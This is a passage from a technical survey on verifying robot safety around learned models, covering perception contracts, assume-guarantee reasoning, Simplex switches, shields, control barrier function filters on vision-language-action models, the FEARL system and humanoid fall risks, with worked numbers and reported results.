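GPT-4o is a learned checker here, so its approval doesn't prove that a plan will work. Wu and colleagues report that such models can misjudge fine contact between gripper and object, and scenes where one object hides another. Suppose one in five sequences achieves the step, and the checker accepts 90% of the good sequences and 10% of the bad ones. About 31% of the accepted sequences would then be bad. The checker is also given only the first image of the run and the predicted final image for the step. A sequence could therefore pass even if the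 arm knocks someone's hand aside while moving the soup to the basket.

### What a checked plan guarantees

Even if the translation is right and the robot carries out every command, a plan that reacts to its surroundings depends on perception. In the driving rule that Yang and colleagues checked, the program learns whether a pedestrian is there by calling a function, and the proof takes the function's answer as true. With a hat for the answer that a learned perception system gives, the checker has actually proved

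$$\Box(\widehat{\textit{person}} \Rightarrow \bigcirc\,\neg\textit{drive})$$

As with the scene graph, this protects real people only if the network never misses one, whereas false alarms merely make the robot wait.

For other rules, false alarms are the dangerous error. For example, if the robot may let go of a glass only when a hand is holding it, the glass falls when the network detects a hand that isn't there, while a missed hand only delays the handover. Engineers can use the checked formula to work out which error is dangerous for each predicate, and tune the network to make that error less often, even if it then makes the other error more often. This doesn't work if both errors are dangerous for the same predicate, for instance if the robot must stop when it sees a person and may unlock the medicine cabinet only when it sees one.

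Learned systems also often misjudge whether a task has succeeded, and a formula that contains *delivered* depends on that judgment. Li and colleagues report that on a benchmark of robot failures, the best of thirteen detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5.

When a language model writes the rules from a map, a perception error can cause it to leave out a rule. In one of RoboGuard's tests, the map contained no person at first, so there was no rule against driving into one. RoboGuard added the rule once the robot had found the person. If the robot had failed to recognise the person, the plan would have passed a check with no rule about people.

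If a plan passes the check, the robot's commands satisfy the formula for every sequence of answers the perception system might give, though the answers themselves may be wrong. The check rules out errors in the plan's logic, including ones that testers would be unlikely to find, such as the missing second look before driving.

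## Joining separately verified parts by contracts

A checked plan relies on answers from the perception system, which another team may have built and verified. Assume-guarantee reasoning combines such separate results into a claim about the whole robot. The contract ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩ means that the outputs of module *M* satisfy the guarantee *G* whenever its inputs satisfy the assumption *A*. If *M*₁ passes its outputs to *M*₂, the rule is

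$$\frac{\langle A_1\rangle\, M_1\, \langle G_1\rangle \qquad \langle A_2\rangle\, M_2\, \langle G_2\rangle \qquad G_1 \Rightarrow A_2}{\langle A_1\rangle\ M_1; M_2\ \langle G_2\rangle}$$

If everything above the line is true, so is the statement below it. Each team can prove its own contract without knowing how the other module works, but somebody also has to check that *G*₁ implies *A*₂. That check fails for the camera software and the motion software, because the camera software locates people to within 10 centimetres and the motion software needs their positions to within 5.

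### Which number comes from which module

Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre a second towards a person who is standing still. It takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

$$1 \times 0.2 + \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 \text{ metres}$$

If perception guarantees the distance to within 0.1 metres, a reading of 0.55 metres may mean a true distance of 0.45. The robot therefore has to react as soon as the measured distance falls to 0.55 metres.

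| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The air is clear and the person is in view. | The reading is within 0.1 m of the true distance. |
| Controller | The reading is within 0.1 m of the true distance. | The speed is at most 1 m/s, and the brakes engage within 0.2 s once the measured distance reaches 0.55 m. |
| Brakes | The floor is dry. | The robot slows by at least 2 m/s². |

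The 0.2 seconds have to include the wait for the next image, because the distance may pass 0.55 metres just after the camera has taken one. At thirty images a second, the robot covers about 3 centimetres between images.

Suppose fog doubles the perception error to 0.2 metres. A reading of 0.55 metres may then mean a true distance of only 0.35 metres, and the robot would hit the person at about 0.63 metres a second. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the perception contract limits the error to 0.1 metres only in clear air.

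The contracts also show what engineers can change while leaving the brakes as they are. They can make the robot react at 0.65 metres, or keep it reacting at 0.55 metres and limit its speed to 0.85 metres a second, at which it needs only 0.35 metres to stop. Either way, the robot has to detect the fog or always drive as if there were some.

### Perception contracts

This example assumes the figure of 0.1 metres. A real perception network comes with no such number, so engineers have to find one that the network meets and that is small enough for the controller. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed perception contracts for this purpose, starting with the bounded estimates described in the section on camera models.

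*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a perception contract as a function that maps each true state *x* to a set *M*(*x*) of permitted readings. The contract must meet two conditions, conformance and correctness. Conformance requires the real perception software to produce only readings from this set, in all the states and conditions the contract covers. Correctness requires the closed loop to satisfy its requirement for any readings from the set. A larger set makes conformance easier but correctness harder.

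The first test simulates an aircraft landing by camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes as it descends. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and direction. The brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun vary.

An algorithm learns the contract from data. It samples combinations of aircraft state and lighting, runs the actual perception software on the images, and fits one function to the centre of the readings and another to the radius that contains a chosen share of them. Li and colleagues wanted to be 99.9% confident that at least 90% of readings conform, and allowed one percentage point for the difference between the sample and the truth. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is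 likely to be from the true average, then requires

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.001}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 34{,}500$$

samples, and they used 40,000. Strictly speaking, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before the sampling. The algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so the true share could be a little lower.

A second tool computes the aircraft's reachable set under the contract. If the set extends outside the boxes, the algorithm splits the starting positions, discards the lighting conditions with the largest errors and fits a new contract. After 12 rounds, the reachable set stayed inside the boxes. In one discarded condition, the sun's angle produced so much glare that the network could not locate the runway, even though brightness was close to normal. In dimmer surroundings, sun from the same angle helped the network. The aircraft left the boxes in eight of ten simulated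 landings under discarded lighting.

Under the theorem, the aircraft stays inside the boxes if every reading conforms. Li and colleagues also ran 30 new landings under the remaining lighting conditions, and 98.6% of about 30,000 readings conformed. On average, about 14 readings per landing didn't, so the theorem probably applies to few of these landings. It covers an aircraft with slightly better perception. All 30 landings were safe, but one left the computed reachable set. For their second test, a racing drone with 12 state variables, they required only 70% of readings to conform because the perception software was so sensitive to fog and darkness.

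### Using a contract while driving

A moving robot has a reading but doesn't know its true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore invert the contract:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}$$

This set contains every state that could have produced the reading *y*, and the controller acts as if the riskiest were the true state. In the stopping example, a reading of 0.55 metres could come from any distance between 0.45 and 0.65 metres, so the robot acts on 0.45. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) uses a similar idea, with a function that gives an error bound for each reading.

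Miao and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With real perception networks, the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe, but the car collided or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe.

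In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the set, so the contract didn't hold. The set was estimated by a small network trained on about 5,000 examples, rather than derived from a proved contract. On new data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

The method also assumes that any action safe in the riskier state is safe in the less risky one. Hard braking meets this condition when the only danger is the car in front, but not when another car is close behind.

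### A failure probability for each kind of light

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) directly calculate the probability of an accident, which a perception contract doesn't give when some readings fall outside it. One of their cases is TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. They divide the aircraft's distance from the centreline into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. The aircraft fails if it gets more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

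They estimate the assumption about perception by counting. If *C*(*s*, *y*) is the number of test images from state *s* that the network reads as *y*, the model gives this reading the probability

$$\alpha(s)(y) = \frac{C(s,y)}{\sum_{y'} C(s,y')}$$

This works for a network of any size and doesn't require a model of the camera, but the counts depend heavily on the light. TaxiNet identified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but in only 53.87% of dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network's output for dark images was more often that the aircraft had turned to one side than the correct answer.

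Watson and colleagues therefore make a separate table of probabilities for each kind of light and combine each table with the controller and the equations of motion. A scenario is 20 steps in one kind of light. Two scenarios in sequence follow nearly the same rule as two modules. If the first leaves the aircraft in a condition that the second assumes, and their failure probabilities are at most ε₁ and ε₂, the probability of failure across both is at most 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂). For particular sequences, the researchers compute the exact worst case over a set of starting conditions. The figures below are for an aircraft with at least a 90% probability of starting near the centreline and roughly parallel to it.

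| Light | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

A single model for all images would have hidden the fact that this aircraft is about ten times safer in good light.

The rule also covers unplanned sequences. For *k* bright or dark scenarios in any order, given a suitable starting condition, the failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ. This bound is 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five, which is too high to be very useful. The rule gives better results for a simulated model race car that steers by laser distances. In the model, the car never fails on any number of straight segments, but its failure probability on four consecutive left turns is up to 33.8%. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the absolute figures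 because their models are so coarse.

The model also treats each reading as an independent random draw, given the state and the light. Real errors probably persist from one reading to the next. If the network misreads a skid mark in one image, it is likely to misread the same mark in the next, and several errors in the same direction are more dangerous than the same number spread at random.

### Circular reasoning and new surroundings

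Perception errors depend on where the controller steers, and the controller steers using perception's output, so the reasoning can look circular. A contract has to hold in every state the aircraft can reach, but engineers need the contract to find out which states those are. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They start with a very generous estimate of the reachable states, fit the contract there, and then prove that the aircraft stays within a much smaller region.

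Two contracts that depend on each other can also be joined by reasoning forward in time. Suppose a camera is guaranteed to measure distance to within 0.1 metres only while the robot faces within 30 degrees of the person, and the controller is guaranteed to keep the robot within that angle only while the measurement is that accurate. If the robot starts within that angle, its first reading is accurate. The controller then keeps it within the angle, so the next reading is accurate too, and so on for every later step. Without the assumption about the start, the reading could be inaccurate and the robot could face the wrong way at every step.

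This argument holds only if each reading depends on the present state and conditions alone. The racing drone's perception software combines the current image with earlier ones, and Li and colleagues note that rapid turns can affect its accuracy. They therefore sampled along the planned route, so a new route may require a new contract.

New surroundings can also invalidate a contract, because its numbers come from samples. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only if conditions in use resemble those in the data. The offline check in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* estimates the probability that the old perception model still applies. In one test, a simulated agent drives to a point whose position it can only estimate. In four sets of runs under the original conditions, the estimated probability was 65% to 78%. In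 ten sets with a large systematic error, it was zero, and the agent reached its goal in at most about half of the runs.

The test excluded smaller errors, which are the hardest to notice in a real home, because the researchers couldn't establish whether the old model still covered them. The overall figure is also a median over all states, so it can be high even if the model fits poorly in a few states, such as those closest to an obstacle. Each set contained 1,000 runs, which is a lot to collect in a home before the robot is allowed to work there.

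### Growing margins and missing clauses

Worst-case margins add up. In the foggy example, the robot needs to react at 0.65 metres. If the person may also walk towards it at 1.5 metres a second, they can cover 1.05 metres in the 0.7 seconds the robot takes to react and stop, which raises the distance to 1.7 metres. If the robot slows to 0.2 metres a second, it still needs 0.7 metres. The perception error and the person's movement during the reaction time don't depend on the robot's speed, so even at a crawl it needs 0.5 metres and could never hand anyone a glass.

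Miao and colleagues offer the best evidence against this objection. In the scenarios that their correction made safe, the car took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. The margin depends on the reading, so the car acts cautiously only when the reading is consistent with a dangerous state. But a robot that hands over a glass always has to get close to something, which a car following another rarely has to do. Engineers would probably need a more accurate short-range sensor for the handover, or a different requirement, such as a limit on contact force.

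Zheng and colleagues, who argue for modular reasoning in their AAAI agenda, note that failures also arise when modules set the wrong priorities or coordinate badly. If the contracts are proved and fit together, the robot can't break the requirement that follows from them, but it can still do something harmful that no contract mentions. For example, the robot might stop in a doorway because a person is standing there, back away, and try again as soon as the person moves. Perception, planner and controller could all meet their contracts while the robot blocks the doorway all afternoon. The missing proof is that the robot eventually makes its delivery.

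Sometimes the missing clause concerns a shared resource. A perception network and a mapping program may each meet their deadlines when running alone on a processor but miss them when they share it. Their contracts should have stated how much processor time each needs. Engineers can easily add such a clause once they know about the problem, but the rule for combining contracts doesn't help them find it.

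### What a language planner can guarantee

A contract between perception and a controller is stated in physical units such as metres and seconds. A language planner outputs words or calls to the robot's functions, so its contract is harder to connect to the others. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) expresses contracts for language-model agents as temporal-logic formulas about the calls they make. In one example, the contract assumes that a service supplies valid authorisation data and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Other guarantees state that whenever one particular call occurs, another eventually follows.

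For the errand, the planner might guarantee that every call to pick up a glass is eventually followed by a call to hand it over. This is a guarantee about the order of events and has no unit. The motion controller needs quite different information:

| What the controller needs | Unit | Where a guarantee could come from |
|---|---|---|
| A command that it can carry out | None | A program that compares the command with a list |
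| The position of the glass and the age of that measurement | Metres, seconds | Perception |
| A speed limit | Metres per second | A program that caps whatever the planner requests |
| The grip force | Newtons | Measurements of the glass |
| Confirmation that this is the glass the person meant | None | Possibly the person |

None of the guarantees in this table come from the language model. Simple programs can check the command and the speed, and the other quantities come from sensors, measurements or people. So to prove that the robot doesn't hit anyone, engineers should assume as little as possible about the planner and make the controller safe for every command on the list. This approach doesn't work for requirements that depend on the meaning of an instruction. The controller can't distinguish a glass of water from a glass of vinegar, and proving that the planner chose the right one would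 require a definition of "right" for every possible instruction.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes contracts that hold with a stated probability. Its example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. Three layers check the plan, and each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If each guarantee had a 99% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all three would hold about 97% of the time. For the language part, however, the 99% would have to be estimated from a sample of instructions, and residents might phrase theirs differently.

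A formally checked plan can still rest on assumptions that no module guarantees. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, lists four such weaknesses: incomplete predicates, stale perception, missing contact assumptions and infeasible geometry. For the errand, engineers could address each with a contract clause.

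| Weakness | Example | Clause that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete predicate | The map marks the glass as "reachable", but a jug is in the way. | The arm has a collision-free path to the glass. |
| Stale perception | Someone has moved the glass since the last image. | The measured position is at most 0.5 s old, and the glass is at rest. |
| Missing contact assumption | The glass is wet and slips. | The coefficient of friction is at least 0.2, and the glass withstands 10 newtons. |
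| Infeasible geometry | The robot can grasp the glass but can't then turn it upright under the tap. | The arm can move from the end of each step to the start of the next. |

The "reachable" example shows how two modules can work as specified and still make no progress together. According to Kim and colleagues, a task planner may keep producing logically correct plans that the motion planner rejects, so the robot replans endlessly. They also warn that evidence about one layer can't replace evidence about another, so a formally verified plan doesn't imply safe contact.

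Planners that combine tasks and motions can deal with part of this. They search for grasps, arm positions and collision-free paths while they choose the steps, and some report failed motions to the language model so that it can revise the plan. This lets the robot detect before it moves that the jug is in the way, but not that the glass is wet, because the geometric model doesn't include wetness.

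## A small verified safety module around a large unverified model

Even if engineers can't prove anything useful about a language planner or a VLA, they may be able to prove something about the last component before the motors. Let *z* be whatever the large model outputs, *s* the readings of a few simple sensors, and *M* the last component, which chooses the action. The claim is then

$$\forall s \in S,\ \forall z \in Z:\quad M(s,z) \notin \text{Unsafe}(s)$$

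Unsafe(*s*) contains the actions that a rule forbids at readings *s*, such as driving forward with an obstacle 10 centimetres ahead. Because the claim covers every *z*, it does not depend on the size of the large model, or on whether that model misreads the instruction or follows a malicious one. VeriPhy's control monitor does the same job for the corridor robot.

The claim covers only rules about the readings in *s*. A robot that brings vinegar instead of water can satisfy it on every trip.

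### A backup controller and a switch

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It combines an unverified advanced controller with a simple, verified backup controller, and a switch chooses between them. The proof depends on the recoverable set, the states from which the backup provably keeps the robot safe. The switch leaves the advanced controller in control only if every state the robot could reach before the next check is recoverable.

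The robot in the contract example needs 25 centimetres to brake from its top speed of 1 metre a second. If the switch checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel 10 centimetres between checks. The VLA can therefore control the robot freely while a person standing still is more than 35 centimetres away. At 35 centimetres or less, the backup controller applies the brakes. Engineers have to prove that the brakes work from every recoverable state and that the switch acts early enough, and neither proof involves the VLA.

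This switch is crude because it does not depend on the VLA's next command. At 30 centimetres, the backup keeps the robot still even if that command is to back away.

### Shields that correct single actions

A shield checks each action the policy outputs and replaces only the unsafe ones. If there is a wall on the left and the policy outputs a left turn, the shield might turn the robot right instead. Engineers can generate some shields automatically from a temporal-logic formula such as "always not *hit*".

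Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show why a policy that does well in tests may still need a shield. They trained more than 250 small networks on each of two simulated navigation tasks. On one task, the five best networks succeeded in 91% to 97% of runs and never collided in 100 random trials. Yet for each of the five, a verification tool found inputs that would make the network steer into a wall. The robot may never encounter some of those inputs, but the trials can't show which.

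Their shield prevented every collision, but computation took 31 to 40 times as long when it ran at every step, even though it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. They therefore looked for regions of inputs in which the network is safe without the shield. ε-ProVe uses sampling to propose such regions, and Marabou, a sound verification tool, then checks each one. The shield runs only outside the regions that pass.

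A shield also has to check for collisions far enough ahead. One that forbids only actions that cause a collision in the next tenth of a second would let the robot drive at full speed until it was 10 centimetres from a person, where braking no longer helps.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids this problem by limiting how fast the robot may approach danger. Engineers choose a function *h* of the state that is positive or zero when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. Every action must then satisfy

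$$\dot h(x,a) \ \geq\ -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The dot stands for the rate of change, and α is a rate constant. Let *h* be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 metres, and let α be 1 per second. A robot 1 metre from a stationary person has *h* = 0.5, so it may approach at up to 0.5 metres a second. At 0.6 metres the limit is 0.1 metres a second, and at 0.5 metres the robot may not approach at all. If it always drives at the limit, *h* shrinks as 0.5e⁻ᵗ. The robot is 68 centimetres from the person after one second and 52.5 centimetres after three, and it never gets as close as 50 centimetres.

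The filter looks for the allowed action closest to the one that the policy proposed:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\ \lVert \tilde a - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,\tilde a) \geq -\alpha\, h(x)$$

If the VLA outputs a velocity of 0.8 metres a second towards the person and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the person to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

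The robot's brakes limit how large α can be. A larger value lets the robot approach faster and brake later, but a robot driving at the limit with speed *v* has to slow down at a rate of α*v*. If its top speed is 1 metre per second and it can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, α can be at most 2 per second. With α at 4 per second, the filter would require the robot to brake from top speed at 4 metres per second squared, twice what it can manage.

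Sometimes no action satisfies the condition. At a distance of 1 metre, the condition allows the gap to shrink by at most 0.5 metres a second. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second, the robot has to back away at 1 metre a second. At any shorter distance, it would have to exceed its top speed. The proof must exclude such states or show that the robot never enters them.

### Filters on vision-language-action models

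Since late 2025, several groups have added barrier functions to VLAs without retraining them. In *VLSA* (2025), a vision-language module picks out the most critical obstacle and locates it in three dimensions, and the filter then keeps the gripper away from it. An obstacle that the module overlooks doesn't appear in *h*, so the filter doesn't protect against it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the VLA's own attention to guide the filter, so the filter depends partly on the model it is supposed to guard. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) extends the protection to several links of the arm.

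*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Its software divides the workspace into small cubes and marks the ones that contain an obstacle. It then solves Poisson's equation to get a function *h* that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. The filter applies the barrier condition at 679 points on the arm and the held object. To protect the surface between these points, the software enlarges the obstacles by the distance between neighbouring points.

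Smaller cubes represent a cluttered table better but take longer to update. With 1-centimetre cubes everywhere, an update took 262 milliseconds, which is slow if someone reaches across the table. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore used 3-centimetre cubes for the whole workspace and 1-centimetre cubes near the task, which cut the update time to 8.5 milliseconds.

They tested the filters with π0.5 on 1,600 simulated runs for each method, with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path:

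| Method | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| *VLSA*, gripper only | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| *VLPSA*, without the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| *VLPSA*, whole arm and held object | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The last filter had about a third as many collisions as *VLSA*, but completed fewer tasks. In one group of tasks it cut the completion rate from 49.5% to 39%, partly because the VLA kept reaching for objects that the filter blocked it from touching.

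The theorem rules out collisions if its assumptions hold, but almost 9% of runs had one. Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons: the sensors never detected some obstacles, some objects slipped in the gripper, and the simulator registered contacts with invisible parts of objects, which made the arm deviate from its commanded speed. Each of these violated an assumption of the theorem. These assumptions could also fail in a real kitchen, although the third cause would take a different form there.

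The filter kept a real arm away from clutter, a ball and a person who repeatedly interfered, while the arm twice placed a banana in a bowl. Because the robot has to touch the banana and the bowl, the software deletes the area around them from the obstacle map. For the errand, it would have to delete the area around the glass, which might also remove the fingers of someone already touching the glass from the map.

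Some filters give up the guarantee so that they can always return an action. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a standard filter with a slack variable, which lets the optimization program violate the barrier condition in exchange for a penalty. This is practical when no action satisfies the condition, but the filter then favors safety without proving it.

A safety filter can prevent every collision and still make the robot fail its task. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, put an obstacle in the direct path of a real arm controlled by the VLA π0.5. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in all 20 runs of each task, but still put a sponge in a basket in 30% of runs and closed a drawer in 45%. With a filter, it never hit the obstacle, but success fell to 5% on both tasks. The filter had pushed the arm into positions that hardly appeared in the VLA's training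 data, and the VLA could rarely finish the task from there.

Varied demonstrations largely solved this problem. After people showed the robot several routes to the goal, π0.5 succeeded in 65% to 90% of filtered runs. The filter was still needed, because without it the retrained policies avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of runs on the sponge task, and in 35% to 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

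All these filters need a function *h* that measures the distance to an unsafe state. There is no simple formula for *h* when the danger is spilling, so *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) learns it from images. One of the learned filters in its experiments prevented spilling but also stopped the robot from lifting a bag. A learned *h* is also another neural network, so someone has to prove that it is accurate.

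### FEARL: a verified network as the last component

In FEARL, the June 2026 system by Corsi and colleagues, the last component is a small neural network that chooses the action from a few sensor readings and a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers. A large controller produces this vector from the camera image and the instruction. The controller's final function keeps each number between −1 and 1, so a proof can cover every vector the controller might produce.

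The safety module is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. It takes 11 distance readings and 16 context numbers as input and has three possible actions, which comes to about 2,000 parameters. The vision-language-action (VLA) backbone that supplies the context numbers has about 256 million.

Corsi and colleagues tested the design on three kinds of simulated task. In the playground, a disc moves towards a coloured target on a flat surface, and the safety sensor gives the disc's position. Indoors, a wheeled robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward. It uses lidar, a laser sensor, to measure the distance to obstacles in 11 directions across the half-circle ahead. A typical indoor rule forbids driving forward when the rays ahead measure 20 centimetres or less. Outdoors, a four-legged robot receives its position and heading, and the rules forbid it from moving outwards within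 2 metres of the boundary.

Before deployment, ε-ProVe looks for the input regions where the small network's actions satisfy all the rules. In those regions, the robot carries out the network's action unchanged. Elsewhere, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Actions replaced |
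|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoors, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoors, VLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoors | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

With the shield, there were no violations in the simulated tests. The VLA version's success rate fell the most, by 12 percentage points, although the shield replaced only about one action in 90. This was perhaps because it replaced actions when the robot had to get past an obstacle.

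The physical test used a wheeled robot with an arm in an area of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The controller was a language model without a view of the room, not the VLA, and the certified share was 77.1%. In 18 runs with the shield on, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and had no collisions. With the shield off, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. This is good evidence that the shield helped, although 18 runs are too few to rule out a substantial collision rate with it on.

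### How much FEARL's certificate covers

The certificate is probabilistic. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) describe ε-ProVe, which draws *n* random inputs from a region and labels the region safe if none of them leads to a violation. At least a share *R* of the region is then safe, with confidence 1 − *R*ⁿ. For the 3,500 samples in FEARL's simulated tasks and *R* = 99.5%, the confidence is almost 100%, but up to 0.5% of the region may still be unsafe.

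The physical robot's certificate used only 100 samples. The same formula gives 39% confidence for a single region, whereas Corsi and colleagues report 97.6% for the certificate. The higher figure may come from combining many regions, but they don't derive it.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues had closed this gap in 2024 by rechecking every region with Marabou. FEARL's description doesn't include that step, though a sound check of such a small network may well be feasible. An easier remedy would be a program that checks the indoor rules at every step, which would take only a few comparisons. The robot would then obey the rules even if the certificate were wrong, and the certificate would only help engineers estimate how often the shield might interfere.

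The certified share measures volume, which says little about how often the robot meets an uncertified input. In the table, the VLA version has a larger certified share than the custom controller, but the shield replaced its actions nine times as often. Corsi and colleagues give a bound on the rate of violations in the certified region:

$$\text{violation rate} \ \leq\ \rho \cdot \bar d \cdot \mu$$

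Here ρ is the unsafe share of the region (at most 0.5%), μ is the region's share of all inputs, and *d̄* measures how strongly the robot's visits concentrate on particular inputs. If the robot spent all its time in 1% of the input domain and visited that part evenly, *d̄* would be 100. With μ at 78.9%, the bound would then allow violations in up to 39% of steps. This concentration is realistic, because neighbouring lidar rays usually hit the same wall, while most of the input domain consists of scans with unrelated distances.

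The 82.7% may also include many cases in which the rules forbid nothing. Corsi and colleagues define it as a share of the whole input domain, and outdoors the rules forbid an action in exactly a quarter of all combinations of position and heading. Any action obeys the rules in the other three quarters, so up to 75 of the 82.7 percentage points could come from cases where no rule applies.

Even if the agent always obeyed the rules, it could still collide with something, because each rule covers only one action and the current sensor readings. Indoors, one forward step takes a quarter of a second and covers at most 6.3 centimetres, so a wall measured at 20 centimetres is still at least 13.7 centimetres away after the step. But a person walking towards the agent at 1.5 metres a second covers 37.5 centimetres in that time, enough to close the same 20-centimetre gap before the step ends.

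The rules can also forbid every action. If there are obstacles within 20 centimetres on both the left and the right, the indoor robot may not turn left, turn right or drive forward, which are its only actions. The shield then has no safe action to choose unless engineers add a stop command.

Most of the remaining doubts concern the lidar. Its 11 rays are 18 degrees apart, so at 20 centimetres the gaps between them are about 6 centimetres, wide enough for a table leg. The rules also don't specify whether one short ray triggers them or all the listed rays must be short. If all must be short, even a table leg directly in a ray might not trigger them.

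On the physical robot, the software averages the last three to five scans to suppress noise. Suppose a foot appears 10 centimetres away in a direction previously clear to 3 metres. When four of the five scans show the foot, the average is still 68 centimetres, so the 20-centimetre rule applies only after the fifth. At ten scans a second, that is a delay of about half a second.

If a ray returns no valid reading, the software sets its distance to 3 metres, the maximum. A glass door can cause such a missing reading. The verified network would then treat the way ahead as clear, which is correct given its inputs.

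These problems come from the sensors, the rules and the physics, where engineers can find and fix many of them. The strength of the design is that none of them comes from the large controller. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover hazards a robot has to recognise from an image, such as a glass near a table edge.

### Robots that can't simply stop

Most safety modules rely on a safe last resort, which for a wheeled robot is usually to stop. Stopping can still do harm, since an arm that freezes while pouring water keeps pouring. A walking humanoid has a more basic problem, because it falls over if its motors lose power. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a supplier that is helping to write a standard for such machines, describes this as a challenge that fixed industrial robots don't pose.

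A simple model shows how little time there is. Treat the robot as a weight at height *l* = 0.9 metres above its feet. Without active control, a small lean grows at a rate of

$$\omega = \sqrt{g/l} \approx 3.3 \text{ per second}$$

If a robot's weight starts 3 centimetres off balance, it is about 40 centimetres off after one second. A controller that cuts the power to protect a person may therefore drop the robot on them.

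To stop mid-walk, the robot has to put a foot down roughly *v*/ω ahead of its centre of mass, where *v* is its speed. At 1 metre a second, that is 30 centimetres. If a toddler is sitting there, the robot can either tread on the child or fall. Both are violations, so the proof has to show that the robot never gets into this state. Slowing to 0.3 metres a second reduces the distance to 9 centimetres, which may be within the length of the robot's foot, so it may be able to stop without another step.

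The barrier for a humanoid therefore has to include balance as well as distance. There may be no movement that lets the robot back away from a person and stay balanced. Engineers could give it a slower last resort, such as kneeling, but they would have to prove that it has time and room to kneel. They could also keep people out of the area into which it might fall. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that means at least 1.7 metres in every direction, which would prevent tasks such as handing someone a glass.

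When a robot has to balance, the safety filter may also not be the last component before the motors. In Figure's humanoid, a neural network handles balance and contact, so a filter on the VLA's output passes commands to another unverified network. Similarly, FEARL's four-legged robot uses a separately trained walking policy to turn "forward" into joint movements. Corsi and colleagues assume that this policy completes each movement reliably. If the robot slips, it may cross the boundary even though the small network gave a permitted command.

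*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and finds growing interest in control methods that cope with falls and hardware faults, but also that safety standards lag behind the technology. The number of humanoids is growing fast. Rachman and colleagues cite about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026.

### Safety layers in industry

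Factories have long used a simple form of Simplex. A laser scanner monitors the area around a robot, and when someone enters, a separate safety controller slows or stops the machine whatever the main program commands. Such protective functions are the subject of functional safety, whose basic standard, IEC 61508, grades them by safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that runs continuously, SIL 3 requires less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours on average. The grade describes how reliably the protective function works, but doesn't establish that the robot will never hurt anyone.

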